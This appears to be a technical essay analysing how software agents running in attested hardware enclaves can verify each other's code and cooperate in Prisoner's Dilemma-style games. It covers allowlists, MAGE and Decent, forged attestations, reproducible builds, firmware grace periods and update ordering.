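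Imamura tested this with two small AWS enclaves that each rebuilt the other. Deriving a measurement took just under 7 seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second for hashing the source alone. The enclaves did little besides rebuild each other, and a full-sized agent would probably take longer. The test covered only calculating the expected measurements, not the exchange of attestations that would follow.

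This method is far slower than MAGE's 21.7 microseconds, but it works on any hardware whose measurement follows predictably from the source, whereas MAGE has to be adapted to each manufacturer's hashing procedure. It also lets an agent, or an auditor who has the source of just one member, read the whole group's code and confirm that the recognition is mutual.

Every member receives the others' source code, so none can keep its code secret from the group. In MAGE, a company with proprietary code can instead contribute only the code's partial hash, but its partners would then be promising to cooperate with a program they have not read.

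### Loading the list at launch

Leaving the list out of the measurement also removes the loop, because each owner can build its program first and supply the list when the program starts. But an unmeasured list has the same weakness as an unmeasured prompt. B's owner could run the approved program with a list that omits A, so that B defects while A cooperates. Each agent therefore needs proof of which list the other has loaded.

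For two agents, a configuration field like the one on Intel's TDX is enough. Imamura describes a version for SGX in which the first program's code contains the second program's measurement. The second program receives the first's measurement through a field that is fixed at launch and appears in the second program's attestation. In the disk-space example, A's code would contain B's measurement, and A would check that the field in B's attestation contains A's measurement.

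Zheng and Arden's system, Decent, does this for groups of any size. An agent loads its list at launch and cannot change it afterwards. A small enclave on the same machine then issues a certificate containing the agent's public key, code hash and full list. When two agents meet, each verifies the other's certificate, then checks that the other's code hash appears on the list for the service it claims to provide and that the other's list is identical to its own.

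The second comparison solves a problem that arises when information passes through more than two agents. Zheng and Arden give an example with three, A, B and C:

1. A's code contains the hash of B's code, so nobody can substitute a different program for B.
2. B's code does not contain the hash of C's. B gets that hash from the owner of the machine it runs on.
3. The owner supplies the hash of a malicious program in place of C's.
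4. A sends B confidential data, and B passes it on to the malicious program.

A checked B's code correctly, and B did what its code specified, but A did not check which other programs B would accept. Among the disk-space agents, A might open its disk to B because B's code shares files only with agents on its list, while B's owner has listed a program that publishes everything.

Under the same-list rule, A would reject B at the start, because B's list contains an entry that A's does not. If the lists match, B accepts only programs on A's list, and those programs in turn accept only agents with the same list. The protection therefore extends along a chain of any length. Zheng and Arden used ProVerif, an automated tool for checking security protocols, to confirm that outsiders can neither read nor forge the data that such agents exchange.

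The rule also protects A in its Prisoner's Dilemma with B. If B's owner loads a list without A, B defects, but the certificate shows the shorter list, so A defects too and both owners earn 0.

Decent's agents can run different programs, but their lists must match exactly, whereas the clique-bot requires the programs themselves to match. Suppose B's owner adds a third program to B's list that A's owner would also have accepted. A and B now refuse each other, although each is still on the other's list. Zheng and Arden justify this strictness by arguing that an unfamiliar entry may be a program the other side does not trust.

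MAGE is equally strict, though less obviously. Its table is part of the measurement, so two agents with different tables never match. MAGE therefore also solves the problem with A, B and C, as long as the agents accept only programs in the table. Lanckriet and colleagues note how similar the two schemes are. The main difference is that Decent's agents send each other their lists and compare them, while each MAGE agent calculates the measurement the other would have if it had the same table.

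An agent that deals with two groups whose lists differ has to run a separate copy for each group. Zheng and Arden propose a looser rule for services that keep no information between requests. A group could list such a service together with the shorter list the service itself uses, so that several groups could share it. Their example is a route planner that keeps no record of each trip, so it has no information from one group to leak to another.

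### Asking a third party

Many systems avoid the loop by giving the expected measurements to a party that all sides trust. Chen and Zhang describe the simplest arrangement, in which a server attests both agents and passes the secrets between them. The agents then need no lists, but their security depends on all the server's software as well as their own.

Apache Teaclave instead uses auditors, who examine the source code and the finished programs, then sign the measurements of those they approve. Each enclave contains only the auditors' public keys, and it loads the measurements and signatures when it runs. An auditor's key does not depend on any program's hash, so the developers can build the enclaves in any order. In a guide to AWS's enclaves, Imamura describes a related proposal in which a set number of authorised signers must approve a measurement before a shared database supplies it.

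An auditor can also approve a program that defects. Listing a developer's key has the same weakness, although a rival developer would profit from the defection and an auditor might not. Zheng (2024), in *Building Secure Distributed Applications the Decent Way*, calls a common signing key a single point of failure because an attacker who obtains it can introduce a malicious program into the whole system. Requiring several signatures reduces this danger but does not remove it.

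Apache Teaclave's code includes public and private keys for three fictitious auditors so that developers can test it. If a group forgot to replace these keys, anyone could download them and sign any program, and the group would accept it.

### Adding a member

Starting another copy of a listed program requires no change to any list, which is convenient but also permits the copy attack. The table shows what the existing group has to do before it can cooperate with a new program.

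| Method | Where the expected measurement comes from | What a new program requires |
|---|---|---|
| Self-comparison | The agent's own attestation | A new merged program for everybody |
| MAGE | Partial hashes inside each program | A longer table in every program, and new measurements for all |
| Rebuilding from source | Source code inside each program | New versions of every program that refers to the newcomer, directly or through others |
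| Decent | A certified list loaded at launch | A restart of every agent with the new list, while code and measurements stay the same |
| Trusted third party | Signed measurements loaded while running | A new signature |

In the toy example, suppose that a third program with the partial hash 8 joins the group. The table becomes 13, 11, 8, which changes program 1's measurement from 67 to 9 and program 2's from 49 to 55, although neither program's own content has changed. If program 2's owner installs the new version and program 1's owner does not, program 1 still computes 49 as program 2's measurement, but the actual value is 55, so program 1 defects.

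Tian and colleagues criticise MAGE for this, arguing that a group which must rebuild all its programs together needs someone to coordinate development and release. The coordinator does not have to be especially trustworthy, because each developer can recompute the whole table from the others' programs. But every developer has to act, so any one of them can keep a newcomer out of the existing group by refusing. To admit the newcomer, the others would have to form a new group without that developer.

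When a program joins a group, sometimes only part of the group needs to be rebuilt from source. Imamura shows how to leave a program unchanged if no chain of references leads from it to the newcomer. This saves work in a system where most parts check only a few others, but not in a group where every member must recognise every other.

Decent requires no rebuilding, but a full restart interrupts the service, and agents with the old list refuse agents with the new one until all have restarted. A group can avoid the restart if its original list already names a component that can approve newcomers. The third party's signature takes the least work because the existing agents keep running and their owners need not do anything, but this also means the owners may not notice when a defector joins.

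## When is an approved list safe to act on?

Attestation lets agent A verify which program agent B is running, but A's owner still has to decide which programs to approve. An incorrect entry can be harmful because A acts on its list before it sees what B does.

### The list as a strategy

Agent i has measurement mᵢ and allowlist Lᵢ. Under the list strategy, agent i cooperates with agent j if and only if j's measurement is on i's list (mⱼ ∈ Lᵢ). Each agent checks only its own list, so both cooperate only if each lists the other's measurement. The table gives A's payoff first.

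| | B lists A | B does not list A |
|---|---|---|
| **A lists B** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A does not list B** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with "list" in place of "cooperate". If the owners could choose their lists in secret, each would do better to leave the other off, so neither would list the other.

If A lists B's program but B's program doesn't list A's, A loses a point and B gains 3. This can happen without fraud, because B may be running exactly the program its attestation identifies, but A's owner never checked that program's list. A's owner can avoid the loss by following a safety condition, which is to list only programs that will cooperate with A. A program's record of cooperating with others is not enough, because its list may leave A out.

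A clique-bot cooperates reliably with its own copies, but any other program that lists it gets a payoff of −1. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, compares the clique-bot with four more flexible programs and finds that it cooperates with none of them. One of the four, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, would be safe for A to list even though it keeps no list of its own. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. If A lists this bot and the bot has A's code, A cooperates in that run and the bot does the same.

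An empty list also meets the safety condition, and two agents with empty lists are in equilibrium. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, describes the same problem in a game that Roger Myerson proposed in 1991. Each player names the others they want a link with, and a link forms only between players who name each other. Nobody naming anybody is always an equilibrium, however valuable the links would be. Players in Myerson's game lose nothing by naming someone who doesn't name them back, but A loses a point by listing an agent that doesn't list A, so an owner who lists others first is worse off than one who waits. Gilles (2019), in *Building social networks under consent*, notes that the empty network is an even firmer equilibrium when forming links reduces players' payoffs.

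Unlike Myerson's players, an agent in an enclave can include its list in its attestation, as in Decent. If B's attestation covers its list, listing B without being listed in return yields 0 instead of −1, so A's owner can list B first and wait for B's owner to do the same. A's owner must still confirm that B's code follows the list it presents.

### Why mutual listing is an equilibrium

Let A's owner submit a program X and B's owner a different program Y, each of which lists the other. Both lists are fixed at launch and covered by the measurement, so a program with a different list has a different measurement. Both lists also meet the safety condition: every program on Y's list would cooperate with Y, and every program on X's list would cooperate with X. If attestations are genuine, neither owner can gain by switching programs alone:

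1. X finds Y on its list and Y finds X, so both cooperate and each owner earns 2.
2. Suppose A's owner replaces X with another program, Z, while B's owner keeps Y.
3. If Z is not on Y's list, Y defects and Z earns at most 0, as in the clique-bot proof.
4. If Z is on Y's list, Y cooperates. By the safety condition Z cooperates with Y as well, so A's owner earns 2, as before.
5. No replacement earns A's owner more than 2. The same argument applies to B's owner, so X and Y form a program equilibrium.

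Step 4 depends on every entry in Y's list, including programs that nobody currently runs. Suppose Y also lists W, an old program that defects against Y. A's owner can then replace X with W and earn 3, while B's owner earns −1. X and Y still cooperate when they meet, but they are no longer in equilibrium, because listing W lets A's owner earn more by switching.

The proof also fails if B's owner can swap Y's list after launch, even if the measurement covers the original list. If Y's code includes a command for replacing the list, B's owner could launch Y with the agreed list and then empty it. X would still find Y's measurement on its list and cooperate, but Y would defect. Like a change to an unmeasured prompt, this is an undetectable deviation, which Duclaux and colleagues analyse. A's best response is to defect too.

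A's owner therefore has to check that Y's code cannot remove A from the list. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, code that can only add entries would be safe for A, because a new entry changes only how Y treats the newcomer.

### Three programs with two partnerships

Now add a third agent, C. A and B list each other, and so do B and C, but A and C do not. In symbols, L_A = {B}, L_B = {A, C} and L_C = {B}. If every pair meets once, the results are:

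| Encounter | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both cooperate | 2, 2 |
| B and C | Both cooperate | 2, 2 |
| A and C | Both defect | 0, 0 |

B earns 4 in total, while A and C earn 2 each.

Clique-bots cannot produce this pattern. If A's program is identical to B's and B's is identical to C's, then A's is identical to C's, so clique-bots always form separate groups whose members all cooperate with one another. Lists allow a separate decision about each pair, so three programs, which form three pairs, can have 2³ = 8 patterns of cooperation. Clique-bots permit only five of these, excluding the three in which one program cooperates with two others that do not cooperate with each other. With four programs, lists permit 64 patterns and clique-bots 15.

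B's owner has only established that C cooperates with B, so A's owner cannot safely copy B's list instead of reviewing C. C's list does not include A, so if A adds C, A cooperates while C defects, and A earns −1. If A's list is part of its measurement, adding C also changes that measurement, so B no longer recognises A and defects against it as well. A's total then falls from 2 to −2.

A's and C's owners could each gain 2 points if both added the other, but neither can gain by doing so alone. Economists test such cases for pairwise stability. Jackson explains that a network is pairwise stable if no player would gain by cutting a link, and no unlinked pair could add a link that benefits one of them without harming the other. The example fails this test, so A's and C's owners have a reason to negotiate. They may still not add each other if the burden of reviewing the other's program outweighs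 the 2 points each would gain.

MAGE can support this pattern. All three programs would carry the same table of partial hashes, but each program's code would specify which entries it cooperates with. Decent cannot support it, because A and B would need identical lists. That restriction makes sense if B might pass on to C what it receives from A, but that risk does not arise in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

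### How much error a list can tolerate

So far, we have assumed that every match is reliable. Let q be the probability that a counterpart defects even though its measurement is on A's list. The attestation may be forged, or the reviewer may have approved a program that defects. Genuine hardware does not protect A against a bad review because, as Zheng and Arden point out, an enclave does not stop a malicious program from leaking the secrets it receives. An honest counterpart may also defect because its own check of A fails, for example if A's certificate has expired.

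When A finds a match, it earns 2 with probability 1 − q and −1 with probability q. Its expected payoff is

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q.

A's owner could instead run a program that always defects, which would earn 0. It could not earn 3 from honest partners, because they would not list its measurement and would defect against it. The list strategy therefore does better when 2 − 3q > 0, or q < 2/3. With these payoffs, A's owner could be wrong about almost two-thirds of its matches and still earn more than by always defecting.

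The general threshold uses the standard letters for the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma:

- T is the payoff to a lone defector, here 3.
- R is the payoff to each side for mutual cooperation, here 2.
- P is the payoff to each side for mutual defection, here 0.
- S is the payoff to a lone cooperator, here −1.

The list strategy beats constant defection if

(1 − q)R + qS > P.

Rearranging gives R − P > q(R − S), and therefore

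q < (R − P)/(R − S).

The numerator is how much more A gets from successful cooperation than from not trying to cooperate. The denominator is the difference between A's payoff from successful cooperation and its payoff from being exploited, S. As exploitation gets worse for A, the denominator grows and A can tolerate less error. If S = −10, the threshold falls to 2/12, or 1/6.

| Payoff when exploited (S) | Highest tolerable q |
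|---|---|
| −1 | 2/3 |
| −4 | 1/3 |
| −10 | 1/6 |
| −98 | 1/50 |

An owner could therefore keep a long list for spare disk space and a much shorter one for a disk that holds trade secrets.

The threshold applies to each entry separately. Suppose A lists ten programs and meets them equally often. Nine never defect and the tenth defects 90% of the time. The average q is only 9%, but A loses 0.7 points per encounter with the tenth program, so A's owner should remove it.

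Sources of error also combine. If a match has a 10% chance of being forged and, independently, a 10% chance of relying on a bad review, then q = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Either error alone would be tolerable at S = −10, but together they exceed the limit of about 16.7%.

The two kinds of error differ over time because a bad review affects every encounter with the same program. If A meets one listed program 100 times and the review has a 10% chance of being wrong, A's expected total is 170 points with the original payoffs. A's actual total would be 200 if the review was right and −100 if it was wrong, unless A's owner noticed the losses and removed the entry.

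Forgers, by contrast, can choose whom to approach. Suppose only one owner in 100 can forge attestations, but that owner contacts A twenty times as often as each honest owner does. Forgeries then make up 20 of every 119 matches, or about 17%, which is again just over the limit at S = −10. So q should be the share of A's matches that defect, which can be far higher than the share of dishonest owners.

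### Forged attestations

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract the keys that sign its attestations. The WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), did so on Intel's SGX. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted keys from newer Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, using equipment costing less than $1,000. A third attack, Battering RAM, extracted sensitive data from Intel and AMD servers with a device costing under €50, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its protections do not cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and adds that AMD plans no mitigation.

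This exclusion matters a great deal for agents that represent rivals, because B's owner may have B's server in its own building. With an extracted key, B's owner can sign a statement that any program on A's list is running, while running a program that defects instead. Reviewing the entries carefully does not help, because A is dealing with a different program from the one it approved. Chuang and colleagues showed on BuilderNet, the network of competing Ethereum block builders, that a malicious operator could profit by trading ahead of other people's transactions without being detected.

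The payoff T affects how many owners will try to forge attestations, although it does not appear in the error threshold. A forger earns 3 from each encounter in which an honest partner would earn 2. If a point is worth $10, forging equipment that costs $1,000 pays for itself after 100 encounters. A larger T makes forgery worthwhile sooner, which raises q for everyone who relies on the same hardware.

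Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some blockchain projects are adopting. One checks that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. The stricter one accepts only specific processors known to be in secure places, so A's list would have to name approved machines as well as approved programs. Both defences replace trust in B's owner with trust in whoever runs the data centre, and KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff among possible physical attackers. A hardware fix is unlikely soon, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for one unrealistic.

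Attestations can be forged even when the hardware is in a secure building. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret used to derive a chip's attestation keys. A cautious owner could refuse all attestations from that generation of processors, but would then lose every honest partner that still uses them.

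## What does a single code update do to cooperation?

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adds a comment, which the computer ignores, to one of two identical clique-bots. The two programs still work the same way, but their texts now differ, so they defect against each other. With the payoffs used here, each owner earns 0 instead of 2. Critch notes that a C++ version and a Python version of the same program would also defect against each other.

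Between enclaves, the effect of an update depends on what the hardware hashes. If it hashes the text of a Python script, a new comment changes the measurement. A compiler normally discards comments when it translates source code into machine code, so a compiled agent might keep its measurement. However, two owners can compile identical source code and get different measurements.

### Same source, different measurement

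In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) rebuilt published enclave programs from source and compared the results with the developers' measurements. They asked the developers to explain any differences. The table combines the study's findings with the usual causes of such differences.

| What differs between two builds | How it reaches the measurement | What happened in practice |
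|---|---|---|
| Time of the build | The compiler writes the date into the program | Developers called this a very common problem |
| Folder used for the build | The compiler records full file paths | CCF, a framework for shared applications, matched only when built in the folder `/_w/CCF` |
| File system | The build may read files in whatever order the disk lists them | The hash of Mystikos, which runs Linux programs in enclaves, changed with the file system |
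| Compiler and libraries | Different versions produce different machine code | Gramine, a similar tool, matched only with its developers' exact setup |
| Certificates created during the build | Each build contains a new random value | Two products built on Gramine could not be reproduced at all |

Page order and memory settings change an SGX measurement too, even when the program's files are identical.

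A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and settings always produce exactly the same file. Two owners can then compile the agent separately and get the same measurement. A's owner can also read B's source code, compile it, and check that the result matches the measurement on the list. Without reproducibility, ten owners who each compile the same clique-bot could end up with ten different measurements and no cooperation. They could all install one developer's file instead, but they would have to trust that the developer built it from the source code they read.

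Few enclave programs meet this standard. Of the 115 deployments that Wilde and colleagues examined, 88 lacked either public source code or a reference measurement, so outsiders could not check them. The researchers reproduced only ten of the remaining 27, and three of those required unpublished information from the developers. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used build tools that fix the exact version of every input were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable build system.

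The obstacles seem to be more about priorities than technology. Only one of the 12 developers interviewed treated reproducibility as a priority. Another said one employee had spent five or six weeks making a project's builds more reproducible. Large systems are harder to make reproducible because every component has to be reproducible. The Debian project took 12 years to produce its first fully reproducible image of its Linux operating system, according to *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025).

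### A certificate for each build

Hugenroth and colleagues propose to prove where a program came from without making its build reproducible. Their attestable builds work as follows:

1. A public machine image starts inside an enclave, and the hardware measures it.
2. The image downloads the source code and records its hash before the build begins.
3. The build runs in a sandbox, a closed compartment that prevents the project's build scripts from tampering with the record.
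4. The hardware signs a certificate that covers the image, the source code's hash and the finished program.
5. The developer distributes the certificate with the program and enters it in a public log.

Anyone can check the certificate almost instantly. In Hugenroth and colleagues' tests, the method added 42 seconds of startup time and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox. It worked on the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, and the researchers also tested it on packages that are hard to build reproducibly.

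If A's and B's owners each make an attestable build of the same source code, they may still get different programs with different measurements, each with a valid certificate. To match, the agents would have to compare the source hashes in the certificates instead of their own measurements. Timestamps and folder names would then no longer matter, but Critch's comment would matter again because it changes the source hash.

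The agents would also have to compare build settings, since a setting could leave the cooperative branch out of the finished program. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a build certificate that includes a hash of these settings.

Both agents must also trust the enclave that did the building. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) makes its build system reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild the system's machine image from public source and add that one measurement to an allowlist. The programs it builds then don't have to be reproducible. However, a certificate is only as reliable as the hardware that signed it, so if the build machine turns out to have had a security flaw, the developer may have to repeat the build on a patched machine. If an agent's build is not reproducible, repeating it could change the agent's measurement even though nobody edited its code.

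### Updates that an owner cannot skip

Owners could avoid harmless changes by never recompiling, but some updates are necessary. In August 2026, Intel disclosed a flaw in a library that checks TDX attestations and released a fix (Intel, 2026). An agent that checks its partners' attestations inside its own enclave may contain this library. If it does, installing the fix would change the agent's measurement, and partners with the old list would refuse the agent.

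New model weights have the same effect wherever the measurement covers them. Even a short round of extra training changes the file and therefore its hash. Unlike a code comment, new weights may change whether the agent cooperates, so a partner has good reason to examine them. A build certificate can't help, because developers train weights instead of compiling them from source. In Imamura's design, automated audits examine such files directly.

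An update can also cut an agent off from its own data. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) explains that enclaves typically encrypt saved data with a key that depends on the processor and the exact program. In the disk-space example, only B's enclave holds the key to B's disk. If the old version saved that key in this way, the new version cannot read it, and B can no longer open the disk even to a partner that accepts the update. The paper's toolkit transfers saved data to a new version with about 10 milliseconds of downtime, but it works on enclaves for RISC-V, an open processor design, and not on Intel's or AMD's.

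### A population halfway through an update

Consider a large population of clique-bots in which a share x of agents runs the new version and the rest run the old one. Agents meet in random pairs. Two new agents meet with probability x², and two old ones with probability (1 − x)². All other pairs are mixed and defect, so the probability of a match is

x² + (1 − x)².

Each match pays both agents 2, so average earnings are 2[x² + (1 − x)²]. When half the population has updated, half of all pairs match, and average earnings fall from 2 to 1. Earnings fall even though every agent is honest and both versions cooperate with their own copies.

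With more than two versions, the probability of a match is the sum of the squared shares. If five versions are equally common, two agents match only a fifth of the time, and average earnings fall to 0.4. A population could stay in this state permanently if updates are frequent and spread slowly.

### Why nobody wants to switch first

Suppose the new version is also better and gives its owner an extra benefit b in every encounter, whether or not the agents match. It might use less computing power, for example. A new agent then earns 2x + b on average, and an old one earns 2(1 − x). Switching pays if

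2x + b > 2(1 − x), or x > (2 − b)/4.

For b = 0.2, the threshold is 0.45. The table shows what each version earns as the update spreads.

| Share on the new version | New version earns | Old version earns |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 45% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 2.2 | 0 |

If all owners switch to the new code, each earns 2.2 instead of 2. But the first owner to switch finds no partners and earns 0.2. "All old" and "all new" are therefore both equilibria, and a population can remain stuck on the old code.

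A group of owners could agree to switch together. Once the group exceeds 45% of the population, the remaining owners do better by switching too. But until the new version reaches 90%, the group's members earn less than the 2 they earned before the update, so they have to rely on the others to follow quickly.

The loss can be large compared with the benefit. If the new version spreads at a steady rate from nobody to everybody, an average of one-third of pairs don't match, so the average owner loses two-thirds of a point per encounter. Over a transition of 30 encounters, the owner loses 20 points and gains about 3 from the new version's benefit. Recovering the remaining 17 points takes another 85 encounters at 0.2 points each.

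The same problem arises when the old version has a security flaw. If the flaw lowers its users' payoffs by 0.2 points per encounter, avoiding it is equivalent to a benefit of 0.2, and the threshold is again 0.45. An owner gains by patching first only if the flaw reduces the payoff by more than 2 points per encounter, the full value of cooperation. Owners may therefore knowingly keep a vulnerable program because all their partners still run it. If the flaw is serious enough to force them to patch, they will probably do so at different times, and cooperation will suffer in the meantime.

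The new version cannot solve this by accepting the old one, because the old version would still reject it and every mixed encounter would be a case of one-sided listing. The first owner to switch would lose a point per encounter and earn −0.8 instead of 0.2, while old agents that met the new one would earn 3. The old version must also accept the new one, which is the purpose of an overlap window.

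### Firmware has to match too

Two agents running the same program can still fail to match, because an attestation also reports the version of the machine's firmware, the low-level software that the enclave's isolation depends on. Intel and AMD release new versions to fix security flaws, so a careful agent refuses partners whose firmware is too old.

Owners often cannot update firmware by themselves. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists some fixes that can take effect while a machine is running, but others need a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer and a full restart. An owner who rents a server has to wait for the cloud provider, which Intel says needs time to patch all its machines.

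A patched machine can still look out of date. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, explains that each attestation gives both the firmware version now running and the version from which the machine derived its signing key. Verifiers compare the second version with their minimum, and it can lag behind while AMD issues new certificates. On Intel's TDX, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) says that microcode patches to a running machine do not appear in attestations until the quoting enclave restarts. The virtual machine gets no signal for when to request a new attestation. Intel may also give a fully patched SGX machine a worse status because a performance feature is switched on.

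A firmware mismatch can be worse than a code mismatch because it can affect only one side. Suppose A and B run identical programs, but A's machine has newer firmware. A's agent finds B's firmware too old and defects. B's agent finds nothing wrong with A and cooperates. A's owner earns 3 and B's owner earns −1, although neither tried to cheat. The clique-bot is therefore no longer guaranteed to avoid being the only one to cooperate.

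The program could avoid this by also checking its own machine and cooperating only if both machines pass. Both agents would then reach the same decision, as long as they applied the same standard. But they may use different standards, because each agent loads the standard while running, from signed data that Intel publishes, and Intel keeps several editions of that data valid at once.

A's owner could exploit this by loading the newest edition into its own agent when B's firmware satisfies only an older one. A would then defect. Its measurement would stay the same, so the deviation would be undetectable, like a changed prompt. Since 2025, Intel has published signed numbers that distinguish the editions. Scott_R_Intel's notice on Intel's forum, *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, explains how a verifier can request a particular edition. Approved code could include its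 edition's number in its attestation and defect unless its partner's number is the same. That would prevent the exploit, but the agents would have one more thing to match.

### How long to accept old firmware

Intel keeps old editions valid to give owners a grace period. A verifier that chooses the "early" setting gets the new requirements when Intel discloses a flaw. The default setting, "standard", applies them 12 months later. Intel disclosed one group of TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, so an agent with the default setting will accept machines without the fixes until 10 February 2027.

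Valid editions were once at most six weeks apart, according to Beekman (2025) in *Act now*, written for the security company Fortanix. Intel extended this gap to as much as six months for an update in March 2024, and to 12 months for one that November.

Intel defends grace periods as a way to keep services running. If a new requirement took effect at once, a service might have to turn away a large share of its users because their machines had not yet received the update. Beekman objects that 12 months is far longer than the industry normally allows for patching, and that an infrastructure provider could leave a known flaw open that long. Fortanix has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells products that enforce stricter rules, but the objection is sound for rivals, who have more reason than most to exploit a partner's willingness to wait for an update.

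Strictness can also exclude honest partners by mistake. In 2025, Intel's "early" data required a BIOS update for some machines when a simpler microcode update should have been enough, according to another forum notice, *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*. Intel lets verifiers set their own grace periods, even a different one for each enclave. This suits a company that sets rules for its own customers, but agents that have to reach the same decision would need to agree on the period first.

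The right length for a grace period depends on the payoffs. Suppose a firmware flaw lets owners forge attestations, and 2 owners in 100 would do so. On the day of disclosure, all 100 machines have the old firmware, so accepting it carries a 2% risk. Honest owners then patch their machines, while the two forgers deliberately keep the old firmware. Once 90 honest owners have patched, the forgers own 2 of the 10 machines still on the old firmware, and the risk is 20%. This is well under the limit of two-thirds for the original payoffs, but above the limit of one-sixth for an agent that would lose 10 points if exploited. Refusing old firmware also now excludes only eight honest partners, down from 98. An agent that guards spare disk space could therefore allow a long grace period, but one that guards trade secrets should end it much sooner.

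Refusing old firmware works only if a forger cannot pretend to have the new version. On AMD's processors, the signing key depends on the firmware version, so a verifier can tell that a key stolen through old firmware belongs to the old version. The attack on EPYC Milan processors, which extracts the secret from which these keys are derived, could defeat this protection.

### The case for refusing unknown code

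A small edit can have a large effect, so letting agents accept small changes is risky, even though it could reduce these problems. In the three-line Python clique-bot, changing the "C" in the last line to a "D" produces a program that always defects.

A still seems better off accepting unfamiliar programs if we apply the error threshold for listed programs. If 90% of unfamiliar programs are honest updates and the rest defect, the probability q of meeting a defector is 10%, far below the limit of two-thirds. A then earns 1.7 per encounter by accepting them all.

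The calculation fails because q depends on A's rule. Once A accepts unfamiliar programs, B's owner can write one that defects and earn 3 instead of 2. If other owners do the same, q rises towards 1 and A's average falls towards −1. Refusing unfamiliar programs makes defecting ones unprofitable to write. Critch calls a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, and the clique-bot achieves this by cooperating only with programs it recognises.

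In 2020 attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and added their own code to its updates. As Hugenroth and colleagues recount, the source code showed no change, and customers in industry and government received the altered software. An agent that automatically accepted every update from a trusted developer would have accepted this one, while an exact list would have blocked it until somebody approved the new measurement. That delay is useful only if the approver does more than trust the developer, for instance by rebuilding the program or examining a build certificate.

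This argument justifies refusing code that nobody has checked, but not refusing a checked program because its compiler recorded a different date. In that case both owners lose 2 points and neither is protected. Reproducible builds prevent many of these needless refusals without letting in any new programs. Critch would go further and, instead of comparing texts, search for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

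## How can a new version be approved, and who approves it?

Suppose agent B keeps its allowlist inside its measured code, and A's owner later releases a new version of A. B's list cannot contain the new version, because nobody can compute the hash of a program before it is written. B will refuse the new version until B's owner replaces B as well. The owners could instead let the list change while the agents run, but then whoever can change the list can add a program that defects, and every agent that follows the list will cooperate with it.

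Zheng and Arden faced this dilemma when they designed Decent. They argue that any process for approving new code, or for withdrawing approval, needs the consent of the parties whose security depends on it. The owners can give this consent by fixing the approval rule in measured code and leaving the list of approved programs open. They don't need to know future programs in advance, only which approver may add them. The approver can be a person, a key, a vote or a contract.

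### Updating in the right order

Even with an honest approver, an update can go wrong if its steps happen in the wrong order. An industry group's guide from August 2025, the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance*, recommends this order for services that run many copies of one program:

1. Add the new version's measurement to the verifier's list, so that both versions pass.
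2. Deploy the new version gradually.
3. If the rollout succeeds, remove the old measurement. If it fails, return to the old version and remove the new measurement.

The overlap window is the period in which both the old and new versions pass verification. The Consortium warns that without it, copies not yet upgraded would fail verification and the service could go down. When agents check each other, there is also a risk that one side will cooperate while the other does not, which can happen if steps are done in the wrong order.

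Take ten owners whose agents all run version 1. Each pair meets once, so each owner earns 18. Then one owner installs version 2. The results depend on which versions accept each other:

| Version 2 accepts version 1 | Version 1 accepts version 2 | Version 2 earns in total | Each old agent earns from version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | −9 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 27 | −1 |
| Yes | Yes | 18 | 2 |

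In the second row, the owner has installed version 2 too early and loses a point to each old agent. In the third row, version 2 drops version 1 from its allowlist too early, so any owner who has not yet upgraded still cooperates with version 2 and gets −1. The owners should therefore list a program before anyone runs it and remove it only after everyone has stopped running it.

The new entry has to reach all nine other agents before the first owner upgrades. If it has reached only k of them, version 2 earns 2k − (9 − k) = 3k − 9. If it has reached six, version 2 earns 9 points, half of what its owner would have earned by waiting.

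An owner can also delay the entry deliberately. Zheng and Arden point out that all of an enclave's network traffic passes through the operating system, which the machine's owner controls. B's owner could therefore block the news that version 2 has been approved, and B would then defect against an upgraded A that cooperates with it. Numbering the list's editions can prevent this, as it can for Intel's firmware data, if each agent attests to its edition and requires its partner to have the same one. If each edition also has a start date, it can reach everyone before it takes effect.

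### Who can add code

The simplest way to approve a new version is for the developer to sign it. Each agent lists the developer's key and accepts any program signed with it. SGX enclaves also carry a version number that the developer sets, so an agent can reject any version below a minimum. This stops owners from going back to a flawed release. The version check doesn't protect against someone who steals the key, because the thief can sign a defecting program and give it a high version number.

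Decent can replace the key with a program called a "verifier", an enclave named as an approver in the original list. It checks each new program against a rule written by the verifier's developers and signs the program's certificate if it passes. Existing agents then accept the new program without restarting. The rule could require signatures from everyone whose data is at risk. Since the rule is part of the verifier's measured code, the machine's owner cannot override it. Developers can also limit each verifier to certain services. In Zheng and Arden's ride-sharing example, a verifier for billing programs could not approve the program that matches drivers with passengers.

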